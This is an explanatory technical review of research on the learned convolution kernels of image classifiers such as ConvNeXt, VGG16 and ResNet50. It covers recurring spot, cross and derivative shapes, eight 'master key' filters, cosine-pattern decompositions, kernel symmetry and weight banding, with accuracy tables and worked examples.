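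Babaiee and colleagues decoded 500 evenly spaced codes and printed the results in order. Long stretches of the curve showed much the same pattern, and they named ten patterns by eye. Two are spots, one with a positive centre ("on-centre") and one with a negative centre ("off-centre"). Two are crosses with the same two polarities. Four are first derivatives, horizontal and vertical, and two are second derivatives. They interpret the spots as differences of Gaussians and the derivative shapes as derivatives of those differences. They have no exact formula for the crosses. The sum of a horizontal and a vertical Gaussian ridge comes close, but the learned crosses are stronger in the middle.

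They then compared every trained kernel with 10,000 decoded shapes and counted a kernel as clustered if it was similar enough to one of the shapes. The table gives the results for several families of networks with 7×7 depthwise kernels, all trained on the standard 1,000-class ImageNet dataset.

| Family | Small version | Large version |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt V2 | Tiny: 97.33% | Huge: 82.08% |
| ConvNeXt | Tiny: 95.21% | Large: 91.26% |
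| HorNet | Tiny: 80.71% | Large: 68.58% |
| MogaNet | Small: 78.87% | XLarge: 55.30% |

In ConvMixer, another network of this kind, only 56.64% of kernels fit the clusters. Babaiee and colleagues conclude that more accurate models generally have more kernels that fit. Within these families, however, the share falls as the networks grow. ConvNeXt V2 Huge classifies ImageNet more accurately than the Tiny version, 86.3% against 83.0%, but a smaller share of its kernels fit.

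In ConvNeXt V2 Tiny, recognizable shapes appear in every layer. Spots are the most common overall, followed by crosses and first derivatives, and second derivatives are the rarest. Toward the end of the network, spots and first derivatives become less common and crosses become more common. In the last layer, nearly all the common patterns are crosses, so the deepest kernels are easy to recognize but are mostly not derivatives. Unlike these layers, one late layer in HorNet Tiny has few or no kernels that match any cluster, and the cause is unknown.

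For comparison, Babaiee and colleagues printed random kernels from VGG, ResNet and DenseNet, which use ordinary convolutions, and saw no structure. They judged this by eye, which doesn't rule out regularities that need a frequency analysis to detect. Kernel size may also matter, since most kernels in those networks are 3×3, and the autoencoder did not fit 3×3 depthwise kernels well either. However, similar spots and first derivatives did appear among the 3×3 depthwise kernels of MobileNetV3 with a different clustering method.

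### How close a match has to be

The percentages depend on a threshold. A 7×7 kernel counted as clustered if its cosine dissimilarity to a decoded shape was below 0.3. If dissimilarity means one minus the cosine, as it usually does, the cosine similarity had to exceed 0.7. A kernel could therefore pass even if the shape accounted for only about half of its energy after centring (0.7² = 0.49).

The 0.7 threshold is loose, but a kernel of 49 independent random weights has only about a one in a hundred million chance of reaching it with any given shape. The high percentages therefore reflect real structure in the kernels, although a stricter threshold would have produced lower ones. The count also covers matches anywhere on the decoder's curve, including a small group of shapes that the researchers did not name.

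Babaiee and colleagues suspected that ConvMixer's kernels had the same shapes, obscured by noise. To test this, they trained one ConvMixer from random kernels and another from spots, crosses and derivatives. After 50 passes through the data, 56.65% of the kernels in the first network matched the clusters, compared with 96.03% in the second. The first network reached 66.35% accuracy and the second 69.01%. They ran the comparison once. The kernels in the second network seem to have changed little during training, so the 96% mostly reflects their starting shapes. The gain in accuracy is better evidence, because it suggests that the shapes help the network.

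The depthwise design alone doesn't produce these shapes. When Babaiee and colleagues trained ConvMixer on CIFAR-10, or on only ten ImageNet classes without protection against overfitting, its kernels showed no clear patterns. They take this as a hint that the shapes require a large, varied training set.

### What centring removes

Subtracting a kernel's mean weight also removes the sum of its weights, which is what distinguishes a derivative from an average. Three kernels of three weights show how much this can hide:

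| Kernel | What it computes | Sum | After centring |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 2, 1] | Blur | 4 | [-1, 2, -1] times 1/3 |
| [-1, 3, -1] | Sharpening | 1 | [-1, 2, -1] times 4/3 |
| [-1, 2, -1] | Negative second derivative | 0 | [-1, 2, -1] |

All three are identical once scaled to unit length. Larger kernels keep more of their differences, since a wide spot still looks different from a narrow one. But a bright spot on a flat background can still come from either a blur or a difference of Gaussians. The decoded shapes sum to zero because the researchers centred the kernels, so this is not evidence that the network learned derivatives.

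The original weights provide a fairer test. Babaiee and colleagues summed the weights of each kernel in ConvNeXt V2 and compared the sums across clusters. The sums for first-derivative kernels were centred on zero, a balance the network had evidently learned itself. The sums for on-centre and off-centre spots mirrored each other on either side of zero, and those for crosses were much larger. The name "first derivative" therefore fits a typical kernel in its cluster, but "difference of Gaussians" fits the spots less well, because many of them also average their input.

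### Moving kernels between datasets and layers

If deep kernels have the same few shapes as shallow ones, they may also be interchangeable. In *The Master Key Filters Hypothesis*, Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues propose that depthwise kernels tend toward general-purpose sets whatever the dataset, task or architecture. They divided ImageNet into man-made and natural objects and trained a ConvNeXt Tiny on the man-made half. They then copied its depthwise kernels into a new network, froze them, and trained all the other weights on the natural half.

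| Depthwise kernels | Accuracy on natural objects |
|---|---|
| Trained on natural objects | 86.9% |
| From the man-made network, frozen | 86.9% |
| The same kernels, shuffled across layers | 86.2% |
| Only those of the first three layers, repeated throughout | 86.9% |

These results support the idea that the kernels are general. But if a kernel works about as well in the last block as in the second, its shape is weak evidence of what either block detects.

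The kernels also worked on very different images. ConvNeXt Femto, a smaller version, reached 36.3% accuracy on Oxford Pets, a set of about 3,700 training photographs of cat and dog breeds. It reached 52.4% when retrained with its own learned kernels frozen, and 61.9% with kernels from a network trained on food photographs. Kernels from the pets network lowered accuracy on food by about nine points compared with the food network's own. Kernels from larger datasets usually gave higher accuracy, even when the subjects had little in common.

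Freezing the 1×1 convolutions lowered accuracy far more than freezing the depthwise kernels. On the food photographs, a normally trained network reached 87.6%. With its own depthwise kernels frozen and everything else retrained, it reached 87.3%, but with its own 1×1 weights frozen it reached only 63.6%. This drop may mean only that the remaining weights are hard to train around a frozen part. Babaiee and colleagues advise against concluding that the 1×1 weights hold the specialized knowledge, because the frozen weights came from the same dataset.

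Retraining also makes success with frozen kernels less informative, because 1×1 convolutions can work well even with frozen random kernels like those Gavrikov and Keuper tested. Accuracy fell less in ConvNeXt with transferred kernels than in Gavrikov and Keuper's networks with random ones, but without a test of random kernels in ConvNeXt, it is unclear how much the transferred kernels' shapes contributed.

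### Eight kernels for a whole network

Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues (2025), in *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs*, asked how few shapes a depthwise-separable network (DS-CNN) needs. They started with 50 evenly spaced shapes from an autoencoder with a one-number code. For each kernel f in ConvNeXt V2 Tiny, they found the shape s and the constants a and b that minimized

‖f - (a·s + b)‖

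and replaced f with a·s + b. The constant a sets the kernel's strength and sign, and b is added to all 49 weights. They then removed shapes one at a time, always choosing the one whose loss reduced accuracy least. Accuracy held up until about eight remained. After a second search around the best candidates, they settled on a final set of eight.

When these eight shapes replaced all 6,624 kernels in the network, accuracy fell from 83.0% to 76.7% without retraining. Eight random shapes gave 0.1%, which is chance level for 1,000 classes. Ten evenly spaced shapes from the same curve gave 1.0%, so accuracy depends heavily on which shapes are chosen. The eight shapes also worked in HorNet Tiny, which the search had never used. Accuracy there fell from 82.3% to 76.0%.

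This is stronger evidence than the frozen-kernel experiments, because no other weights could adapt to the change. It shows that the eight shapes preserve most of what the original kernels do for ImageNet classification, though the 6.3-point loss shows the discarded details also matter.

Babaiee and colleagues then trained networks in which the eight shapes stayed frozen and only b could vary within each kernel. ConvNeXt V2 Tiny reached 82.7%, against 82.9% for the ordinary version, and the smaller Pico reached 80.2%, against 80.3%. On Oxford Pets, ConvNeXt Femto reached 66.4% with the eight shapes, compared with 36.3% from ordinary training and 56.0% with kernels transferred from an ImageNet network. On CIFAR-10, which has far more training images, it did slightly worse than with ordinary training, 96.3% against 96.9%. The success on small datasets still depends on ImageNet, since the eight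 shapes came from networks trained on it.

Adding the constant b, called a "bias", to all 49 weights adds b times the sum of the inputs under the kernel to the output. This amount varies across the map, whereas a normal bias adds the same number at every position. Each frozen kernel therefore combines a fixed pattern with an adjustable amount of averaging over 7×7 positions, which in effect gives the network a ninth shape, a uniform blur.

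### Differences, a blur and a sharpening filter

The middle rows of four of the eight kernels show the main types:

```
Filter 2    0.00   0.04  -0.06  -0.46   0.85   0.13   0.07
Filter 5    0.20   0.20   0.54  -0.03  -0.53  -0.20  -0.22
Filter 7   -0.01  -0.03  -0.01   0.98  -0.02  -0.04  -0.02
Filter 8   -0.02  -0.04   0.16   0.92   0.15  -0.04  -0.02
```

Filter 2 is a rough version of [-1, 1], the difference between the centre and its right neighbour. Filters 1, 3 and 4 are, up to sign, the same difference in the other three directions. Filter 5 compares the left half of the window with the right half, and Filter 6 compares the top half with the bottom half. The central weight dominates Filters 7 and 8.

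Lindeberg and colleagues modelled each of the eight filters as a simple operation on a slightly smoothed input. They used one-sided differences for Filters 1 to 4, centred differences for Filters 5 and 6, a sharpening filter for Filter 7 and a Gaussian blur for Filter 8. With their best method, the smoothing has a standard deviation of about 0.5 to 0.8 positions for the one-sided differences and the blur, and about 0.9 to 1.1 for the centred differences. They chose these widths by matching the spread of each model's weights around their centre to that of the learned kernel's weights.

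The kernels match derivatives less exactly than their visible centres suggest. Filter 5 has a first horizontal moment of about -7.8, so the filter measures how fast its input falls toward the right. Its central 3×3 weights contribute only about a quarter of that moment, while the outermost columns contribute about half because they lie farthest from the centre. Lindeberg and colleagues point out that small irregularities at the edges of a learned kernel can change such measurements considerably.

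All eight kernels return zero on a constant input, as a derivative should, but this was guaranteed because the search had normalized their weights to sum to zero. The normalization matters for filter 8. Its printed weights sum to zero and have second moments of about -6.9 and -6.7 in the two directions, so the kernel computes roughly -3.4 times the Laplacian where the input varies gently. To model it as a blur, Lindeberg and colleagues added about 0.039 to every weight. The weights then sum to about 1.9, and the kernel averages its input.

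A kernel with the shape of Filter 8 could thus be a second derivative or a blur, depending on the constant b. Lindeberg and colleagues regard this base level as inessential because a later bias can compensate for it. But a bias can do so only if the average input under the kernel is the same everywhere, which is rarely true of an image or a map of responses.

Filters 7 and 8 also show that a similarity of 0.7 is weak evidence that two kernels do the same thing. One models a sharpening filter and the other a blur, yet their printed weights have a cosine similarity of 0.91. The large central weight dominates the comparison, but the small weights around it determine whether the kernel sharpens or blurs.

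Lindeberg and colleagues assigned each kernel in a trained ConvNeXt V2 Tiny to the closest of their eight models:

| Model | Kernels | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur (Filter 8) | 4,176 | 63% |
| Sharpening (Filter 7) | 915 | 14% |
| Centred first difference (Filters 5 and 6) | 859 | 13% |
| One-sided first difference (Filters 1 to 4) | 674 | 10% |

By this count, fewer than a quarter of the kernels are first derivatives. Every kernel received a label, so the counts include poor matches. The comparison also ignored each kernel's mean weight, so some of the 4,176 "blurs" may act more like second derivatives. That group also includes kernels that match a negative multiple of the blur.

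### How well the idealized kernels work

Lindeberg and colleagues replaced the network's kernels with scaled and shifted copies of their eight models, as Babaiee and colleagues had done with the learned shapes. Without retraining, accuracy was 65.70%, far above chance but 11 points below the 76.7% that the learned shapes gave in the same network. The weights trained with the original kernels evidently depend on details that the formulas leave out.

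They then froze the eight models and trained the remaining weights. Each result in the table is an average of three runs.

| Depthwise kernels in ConvNeXt V2 Tiny | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| Trained in the ordinary way | 82.79% |
| Eight learned shapes, frozen | 82.70% |
| Eight idealized models, frozen | 82.55% |
| Idealized models with trainable widths | 82.61% |

Smoothed differences, blurs and sharpening filters are therefore enough for this network to perform almost as well as usual. The task was easier because the other weights started from a pretrained network and each channel received the idealized kernel that best matched its kernel in a fully trained network. The result shows that the idealized kernels are good substitutes once the other weights adapt to them. The 65.70% figure better measures how closely they reproduce the trained kernels.

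When the widths could vary, they varied widely among the blur kernels and less among most other types. Accuracy barely changed, so the exact amount of smoothing seems to matter less than the type of kernel.

### Networks built from Gaussian derivatives

Researchers have also built networks whose kernels are Gaussian derivatives by design, in every layer. Perzanowski and Lindeberg (2026), in *Scale-invariant Gaussian derivative residual networks*, use kernels of the form

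w(x, y) = Σ_a,b C_ab · σ^(a+b) · g_ab(x, y; σ)

Here g_ab is a Gaussian of width σ differentiated a times horizontally and b times vertically, and C_ab includes any constant factors. The sum runs up to a chosen total order a + b. Training adjusts the coefficients C_ab, so the network learns how to combine the derivatives, but its kernels always lie in the space those derivatives span.

The factor σ^(a+b) makes the responses comparable across sizes. Doubling the size of an image halves its slopes, and doubling σ in the kernel compensates. The network can therefore recognize an object at sizes absent from its training images. Perzanowski and Lindeberg trained on images at one size, tested on copies whose sizes spanned a factor of four, and report that recognition generalized well. Adding connections that skip layers, as in a ResNet, allowed networks that were deeper and substantially more accurate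 than earlier ones of this type.

They also tried a depthwise-separable version, which needed fewer weights and less computation and kept reasonable accuracy. Another variant added the undifferentiated Gaussian (a = b = 0) to the higher layers. This sometimes helped, for instance on resized images from STL-10, a small set of photographs of animals and vehicles. The result fits with the many blurs among ConvNeXt's kernels, since a network limited to derivatives can't average its input within a single kernel.

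According to Lindeberg and colleagues, an earlier network of this type that learned its values of σ also ended up with very fine scales, similar to those in their models of the eight kernels. These networks show that Gaussian derivatives can be useful deep in a network, but not that an unrestricted network would learn them, because the design of these networks allows nothing else.

### What a recognizable kernel leaves open

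As in InceptionV1, a derivative-shaped kernel deep in ConvNeXt measures a change in whatever its input channel represents, which could be fur texture or evidence for a wheel.

The 1×1 convolutions determine what each channel contains. In each block, they combine the filtered channels, and the result is added to the block's input. Tracing a channel back to the image therefore requires following these combinations through all the earlier blocks, including their nonlinear functions. The depthwise kernels show where each block gathers its values, but the same few kernel patterns appear in channels with very different contents.

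The mixing step also determines what happens to a kernel's output. Suppose channels A and B both contain the row 0, 0, 4, 0, 0, and there is no layer normalization. The table shows the weighted sum of their filtered values at the three interior positions.

| Kernel on A | Kernel on B | Mixing weights | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 1, 0] | [1, 2, 1]/4 | 1 and -1 | -1, 2, -1 |
| [-1, 0, 1] | [1, 0, -1] | 1 and 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
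| [-1, 0, 1] | [1, 0, -1] | 1 and -1 | 8, 0, -8 |

In the first row, neither kernel is a derivative, but the result is a negative second derivative. In the second row, both kernels are first derivatives, and the result is zero. The third row uses the same kernels but reverses the sign of one mixing weight, so the two derivatives reinforce each other. The polarity of a depthwise kernel has no fixed meaning either, because a negative mixing weight turns a detector of rises into a detector of falls.

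Lindeberg and colleagues raise a related problem with the idea that ConvNeXt's kernels jointly cover every direction. Their models contain only horizontal and vertical differences, and a weighted sum of the two gives the derivative along any diagonal. Likewise, subtracting a one-sided difference from the opposite one gives a second derivative. Both identities require the two kernels to filter the same channel, but each depthwise kernel in ConvNeXt filters a different one. If one channel contains fur texture and the other wheels, the sum of a horizontal difference from one and a vertical difference from the other is not a diagonal derivative of either. Lindeberg and colleagues therefore apply the idea only to the kernels as a population, not to individual ones.

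## Averages and gradients in the deep kernels of VGG16 and ResNet50

VGG16 and ResNet50 use ordinary convolutions. The kernel slices in their deeper layers look like noise when printed, unlike ConvNeXt's depthwise kernels. In a thesis and a shorter paper from December 2025, Frija-Altarac and Toews looked for regularities that are not visible by eye. They measured how much of each 3×3 kernel consists of an average and two gradients, then tested how well networks perform when their kernels contain only those three components.

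### Nine cosine patterns

The discrete cosine transform (DCT) expresses a grid of numbers as a weighted sum of cosine waves. The JPEG image format applies it to blocks of 8×8 pixels and saves space by discarding the finest waves. For a 3×3 kernel, the pattern with frequency u downward and v across has the value

cos(π(2r + 1)u/6) · cos(π(2c + 1)v/6)

in row r and column c, where r, c, u and v each run from 0 to 2. With only three samples per wave, the cosines reduce to familiar kernels. Apart from scale and sign, frequency 0 gives [1, 1, 1], frequency 1 gives [-1, 0, 1] and frequency 2 gives [1, -2, 1]. Multiplying one of these down the kernel by one across it gives the nine patterns:

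| Down \ Across | [1, 1, 1] | [-1, 0, 1] | [1, -2, 1] |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 1, 1] | Average | Horizontal gradient | Horizontal second difference |
| [-1, 0, 1] | Vertical gradient | Saddle | Vertical change in the second difference |
| [1, -2, 1] | Vertical second difference | Horizontal change in the second difference | Checkerboard |

The two gradients are the Prewitt kernels. Because the nine patterns are perpendicular to one another, every kernel can be written as a weighted sum of them in exactly one way, and the energies of its parts add up to its total energy.

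A kernel made only of the average and the two gradients has weights that lie on a plane:

w(x, y) = a + bx + cy

If one reduces a kernel to these three patterns, a is m00/9, b is m10/6 and c is m01/6. The reduction therefore preserves the sum of the weights and the two first moments. It can change everything else, as three familiar kernels show:

| Original kernel | Energy in the first three patterns | What remains |
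|---|---|---|
| Sobel | 89% | Prewitt, times 1.33 |
| Laplacian | 0% | Nothing |
| Copy of the centre pixel | 11% | Uniform blur |

A random kernel has on average a ninth of its energy in each pattern, so the first three hold about 33%. In the 3×3 kernels of networks trained on ImageNet, Frija-Altarac and Toews found average shares of 79% for VGG16 and 62% for ResNet50, with similar distributions throughout each network. Most of the deep kernels' energy therefore lies in an overall level and a tilt, so they aren't noise. They look like noise because the other six patterns make the level and tilt hard to see in a picture of nine squares.

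### How well three patterns work

To test whether the other patterns matter, Frija-Altarac and Toews trained networks on CIFAR-100 whose kernels could use only some of the nine patterns. The training adjusted the amount of each allowed pattern instead of the individual weights. They started with the lowest frequencies and added higher ones. For VGG16, they also tried removing patterns, starting with the lowest frequencies.

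| Patterns allowed | VGG16, lowest frequencies | VGG16, highest frequencies | ResNet20, lowest frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.5% | 2.7% | 43.0% |
| 3 | 66.6% | 30.6% | 62.8% |
| 6 | 71.6% | 53.5% | 66.8% |
| 8 | 72.9% | 65.7% | 67.6% |
| 9 | 73.0% | 73.0% | 68.1% |

With the average and two gradients, VGG16 reached 91% of its ordinary accuracy and ResNet20, a small relative of ResNet50, reached 92%. VGG16 without any of the three patterns still reached 53.5% accuracy, or 73% of its ordinary accuracy. Since 91% and 73% add up to far more than 100%, these percentages don't measure how much of a network's performance the patterns produce. Later layers can evidently make up for much of what a kernel lacks, as they did for the frozen random kernels that Gavrikov and Keuper tested.

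The comparison between equal numbers of patterns is more informative. Three low-frequency patterns gave more than twice the accuracy of three high-frequency ones, so the choice of patterns matters. However, the highest frequencies may be an unusually bad choice, so three random patterns would be a better baseline. Keeping 91% of the accuracy is also a larger loss than it sounds, because VGG16's error rate rose by almost a quarter, from 27.0% to 33.4%.

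Frija-Altarac and Toews also reduced the kernels of networks already trained on ImageNet, and report that accuracy fell significantly until they retrained the amounts of the remaining patterns. After eight passes through the data, VGG16 recovered to 94% of its original accuracy and ResNet50 to 92%, with the largest gain in the first pass. (These figures are from the thesis; a caption in the shorter paper swaps them.) The trained networks therefore relied on the discarded parts of their kernels, but worked largely without them once the rest was retrained. The same happened when Lindeberg and colleagues replaced ConvNeXt's kernels with idealized ones.

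Only the 3×3 kernels in ResNet50 lost patterns, and the rest of the network partly compensated. ResNet50 kept its 7×7 first layer and the many 1×1 convolutions that mix channels. Its skip connections, which add a block's input to its output, also preserve fine detail that a kernel limited to three patterns would blur.

These accuracy tests all used VGG and ResNet image classifiers with 3×3 kernels. The result may not extend to larger kernels, where three patterns leave out much more. A 7×7 kernel has 49 cosine patterns, and the first three can produce only a uniform level and a single gradual rise across the window. They can't represent the stripes in AlexNet's first layer or the small central spots common in ConvNeXt. A 7×7 kernel that copies the input value at its centre has only 2% of its energy in the average and none in the gradients.

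### Symmetry from early to deep layers

Frija-Altarac and Toews also measured how the antisymmetric share of a kernel's energy changes with depth. They call a kernel symmetric if the share is at most 25%, antisymmetric if at least 75%, and mixed otherwise. In trained VGG16 and ResNet50, early layers were mostly antisymmetric and deeper ones increasingly symmetric. The trend differed between the networks, and they suspect ResNet50's skip connections are the reason.

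Random kernels are the baseline for this comparison, and on average they are more antisymmetric than symmetric. Under the strict definition, a symmetric 3×3 kernel has equal weights at equal distances from the centre, so it has only three free values: one for the centre, one for the four edge positions and one for the four corners. The other six dimensions count as antisymmetric. For independent Gaussian weights, the antisymmetric share follows a Beta(3, 1.5) distribution, with a mean of two thirds. About 40% of random kernels therefore qualify as antisymmetric and only 3% as symmetric.

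A deep layer dominated by symmetric kernels thus departs much further from chance than an early layer dominated by antisymmetric ones. The baseline also depends on kernel size. Random kernels have a mean antisymmetric share of 76% at 5×5 and 80% at 7×7, so most of them would count as antisymmetric under the same thresholds.

A kernel can be antisymmetric under this definition without being a first derivative. The saddle pattern, which gives zero on any ramp, has an antisymmetric share of 100%. A kernel with [-1, 2, -1] in each row computes a negative second derivative, but has a share of 50% because its weights differ between the horizontal and vertical directions. The cosine analysis helps separate such cases. The large amount of energy in the average suggests that many symmetric deep kernels mainly sum nearby activity.

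The trend also describes only about one kernel slice in a hundred, because the count includes only the top 10% of channels in the top 10% of units, ranked by the size of their weights. Frija-Altarac and Toews assume that most of the remaining units have little effect on the network's performance, but the size of a unit's weights is only a rough guide to its importance.

### Spreading and shifting activity

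Their explanation of the two types concerns where activity goes as it passes through the network. A symmetric kernel spreads activity around its original position, while an antisymmetric kernel followed by a ReLU shifts it to one side. The table shows a row with one active position after one and two layers, with no bias and the same kernel in both layers:

| Kernel | Input | After one layer | After two layers |
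|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 1, 1] | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1, 2, 3, 2, 1 |
| [1, 0, -1] | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| [2, 1, 0] | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 2, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 4, 4 |

The first kernel spreads the spot of activity but leaves its centre in place. The second moves the spot one position per layer, because the ReLU keeps only the positive side of the response. The third, which is the sum of the other two, spreads the spot and moves its centre two thirds of a position per layer.

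Frija-Altarac and Toews did the same in two dimensions with 3×3 mixtures of the average and the horizontal gradient. They applied each kernel ten times to a single active position and measured how far the centre of activity moved along the middle row, weighting positions by the absolute value of the output. The last column shows ten times the square root of the antisymmetric share for comparison.

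| Antisymmetric share | Shift with ReLU | Shift without ReLU | 10·√share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 4.7 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| 50% | 7.7 | 7.5 | 7.1 |
| 75% | 8.9 | 4.7 | 8.7 |
| 100% | 10.0 | 0 | 10.0 |

Without the ReLU, a pure gradient's positive and negative values balance around the starting point. With the ReLU, the shift grows steadily with the antisymmetric share, but the relation depends on kernel size. The outermost weights of a 5×5 gradient lie two positions from the centre, but its positive weights span two columns, so it moves a spot by about 1.6 positions on average in the first step.

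Layers that alternate between the kernels [1, 0, -1] and [-1, 0, 1] move a spot back and forth. In *A Unified Framework for the Mechanics of Information in Convolutional Neural Network*, Shukla and Toews (2026) consider a network in which each layer shifts activity left or right at random, with equal probability. After ten layers, the spot is back at its starting point 25% of the time and has moved in the same direction in every layer only 0.2% of the time. Long shifts therefore require many layers whose gradients point in the same direction.

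Shukla and Toews also develop the analogy with special relativity that the 2025 paper introduced. The average corresponds to a particle's mass, the gradient to its momentum, and the greatest possible shift per layer to the speed of light. The analogy motivates the square-root relation in the table, but it doesn't help determine what a channel represents or what a unit detects.

The picture of a moving spot is less accurate in a trained network. For a solid block of activity, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, the kernel [1, 0, -1] followed by a ReLU gives 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0. Only the right edge remains, and applying the kernel again moves that edge further. Frija-Altarac and Toews saw the same with a disc, whose interior vanished while its right edge moved. The kernel computes a difference, so the output is not a shifted copy of the input.

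The ReLU also acts on the sum of all the slices in a unit, not on each slice separately. If the other channels add 2 at every position, the single spot filtered with [1, 0, -1] produces 2, 1, 2, 3, 2. These values are all positive, so the ReLU keeps both the decrease on the left of the spot and the increase on the right.

A symmetric kernel also does not always leave the centre of activity in place. The argument that it does relies on adding the effects of individual positions, which is invalid after a ReLU when the kernel has negative weights. For example, the symmetric kernel [-1, 2, -1] turns 0, 3, 1, 0 into 0, 5, 0, 0 after the ReLU, which moves the centre a quarter of a position to the left. The argument does hold for a blur with only positive weights.

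### Gradients that line up

The slices within a deep kernel also tend to share an orientation. Frija-Altarac and Toews represented each slice by an arrow whose horizontal and vertical parts are the amounts of the two gradients. Within one unit of a middle or deep layer, the arrows usually lay near a common line, some pointing one way and some the other. Such a unit can respond strongly when one pattern lies above another, by weighting the channels for the two patterns in opposite directions. The high-low frequency detectors in InceptionV1 do this for fine and coarse texture.

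They also compared orientations between layers in VGG16, where each 3×3 layer feeds directly into the next except for occasional pooling. For each unit, they compared the main direction of its arrows with the direction of the slices that receive the unit's output in the next layer. The angles between the two clustered around 0 and 180 degrees, whereas random weights gave an even spread. This agreed with a simulation in which a second gradient kernel passed on the least activity when it was perpendicular to the first.

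They suggest that these aligned gradients may explain why training enlarges the region of the image that noticeably affects a unit. If successive kernels shift activity along the same line, distant pixels can have more influence. They leave testing this idea to later work.

### The average kernel of a layer

A second line of evidence for symmetry comes from averaging all the slices in a layer into one mean kernel. Alsallakh, Wroge and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetries in Convolutional Weights*, found that this mean kernel tends to be symmetric in the internal layers of VGG, ResNet and Inception networks. They compared it with its seven rotated and reflected versions, scaling it to unit length first:

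S(K) = 1 - (1/14) Σ_T ‖T(K) - K‖

A kernel scores 1 if none of the seven transformations T changes it. A Prewitt kernel scores 0.31, and a typical random 3×3 kernel scores roughly 0.4. In VGG16 and InceptionV3 trained on ImageNet, the first layer scored lower than the rest, and symmetry tended to increase with depth, especially in VGG networks. An untrained VGG16 did not have this symmetry, so training must produce it.

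A layer with equally many left-facing and right-facing slices can have a perfectly symmetric mean even though the individual slices are asymmetric. For example, [0, 1, 2] and [2, 1, 0] each have an antisymmetric share of 40%, but their mean is [1, 1, 1]. The mean may also be small compared with the individual slices, and scaling it to unit length hides this. The measurement shows that a layer has little overall preference for one side, whereas the count by Frija-Altarac and Toews concerns individual slices.

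Alsallakh and colleagues suggest that symmetry helps when a rotated image keeps its label, as a photograph of a dog does. Two of their examples fit this explanation poorly. A VGG16 trained to count heads had low symmetry, although rotating an image doesn't change the number of heads in it. A VGG16 trained to recognize digits in house numbers had high symmetry in most layers, although a 6 turned upside down becomes a 9.

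They found that randomly flipping training images from left to right made the kernels more symmetric, and this flipping is a more direct explanation for the balance between the left and right sides. Drastically reducing a network's size made its kernels less symmetric, so spare capacity may also matter. They conclude that the causes of the symmetry need further study.

One exception is that symmetry drops sharply in ResNet-18 at layers that move a 3×3 kernel two positions at a time, because these layers use the padding unevenly. On a map 56 positions wide with one zero added at each end, the kernel's first position covers the zero on the left, but its last position stops just before the zero on the right. The weights adapt to this imbalance. Training ResNet50 on 225×225-pixel images instead of 224×224 makes the padding even and restores much of the symmetry.

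Changing the padding can also improve a network's output. Alsallakh and colleagues retrained a network that labels every pixel of an image, this time without zero padding. The network's predictions for an image and its mirror image then agreed on 93.6% of pixels, up from 91.4%. Agreement between shifted copies rose from 95.4% to 98.1%, while accuracy barely changed. The asymmetry in the original kernels came partly from the image borders, so it would have been a mistake to read it as a detector for one side of an object.

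### Horizontal bands in the last layers

In the deepest layers of VGG16 and ResNet50, the gradient arrows share a vertical axis. Frija-Altarac and Toews connect this with a pattern described in *Weight Banding* (2021). Petrov, Voss and colleagues used the factorization from *Visualizing Weights* to make three-colour pictures of the last convolutional layer's kernels, and almost every kernel showed horizontal stripes. The pattern was so uniform that they first took it for a bug.

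In the last layers, a kernel with a band of positive weights above a band of negative ones looks like a vertical derivative, but it computes the difference between a channel's pattern strength higher in the image and its strength lower down. Neighbouring positions in ResNet50's final stage are 32 input pixels apart, so the top and bottom rows of a 3×3 kernel are 64 pixels apart, more than a quarter of the height of a 224-pixel image.

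Petrov and colleagues propose that the bands preserve information about vertical position before the network discards it. Many classifiers end with global average pooling, which replaces each channel's map with its average. These averages reflect how much of a pattern an image contains but not where it is, unless earlier units have already encoded its arrangement.

They tested the idea with a simple network that had six groups of convolutions, followed by global average pooling and a final classifying layer. It reliably developed horizontal bands in the last convolutional layer and usually in the two before it. They then changed one thing at a time:

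| Change | Result in the last convolutional layer |
|---|---|
| Images rotated by 90 degrees | Vertical bands |
| No global average pooling | No bands |
| Averaging only within each row | No bands, but clear bands in the layer before |

The rotated images show that the direction of the bands comes from the photographs, not from a numerical fault that always favours horizontal stripes. The vertical arrangement of things in the photographs is evidently more informative than the horizontal one. The experiment without pooling links the bands to the network's design, but removing the pooling also multiplied the number of weights in the final layer by 49 and led to overfitting. The third result only partly fits the theory. Averaging within rows gives the final layer direct information about vertical position, which could explain why the last convolutional layer no longer needs bands. However, Petrov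 and colleagues were surprised that the bands reappeared one layer earlier.

They repeated the first two changes in InceptionV1, ResNet50 and VGG19. Rotating the images turned the bands in all three networks, and removing the pooling eliminated them in InceptionV1 and ResNet50 but not in VGG19. The standard VGG design has no global average pooling, and its last pooling step only halves the height and width of the map. Loss of position at the last pooling step is therefore not enough to explain VGG19's bands or VGG16's vertical gradients. AlexNet, which also passes a grid of positions to its final layers, shows no bands.

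An example shows how a band can record an arrangement. Suppose one channel responds to sky and another to grass, each with the values below from top to bottom. A unit applies [1, 0, -1] to the sky channel and [-1, 0, 1] to the grass channel, both downward, then adds the results and a bias of -1. The map is padded with zeros.

| | Sky above grass | Grass above sky |
|---|---|---|
| Sky channel | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
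| Grass channel | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| Average of each channel | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Unit's output after the ReLU | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Average of the unit's output | 0.5 | 0 |

The sky and grass channels have the same averages in both images, but the unit's average differs between the images. Both of the unit's slices are vertical first derivatives, but neither measures a change in brightness.
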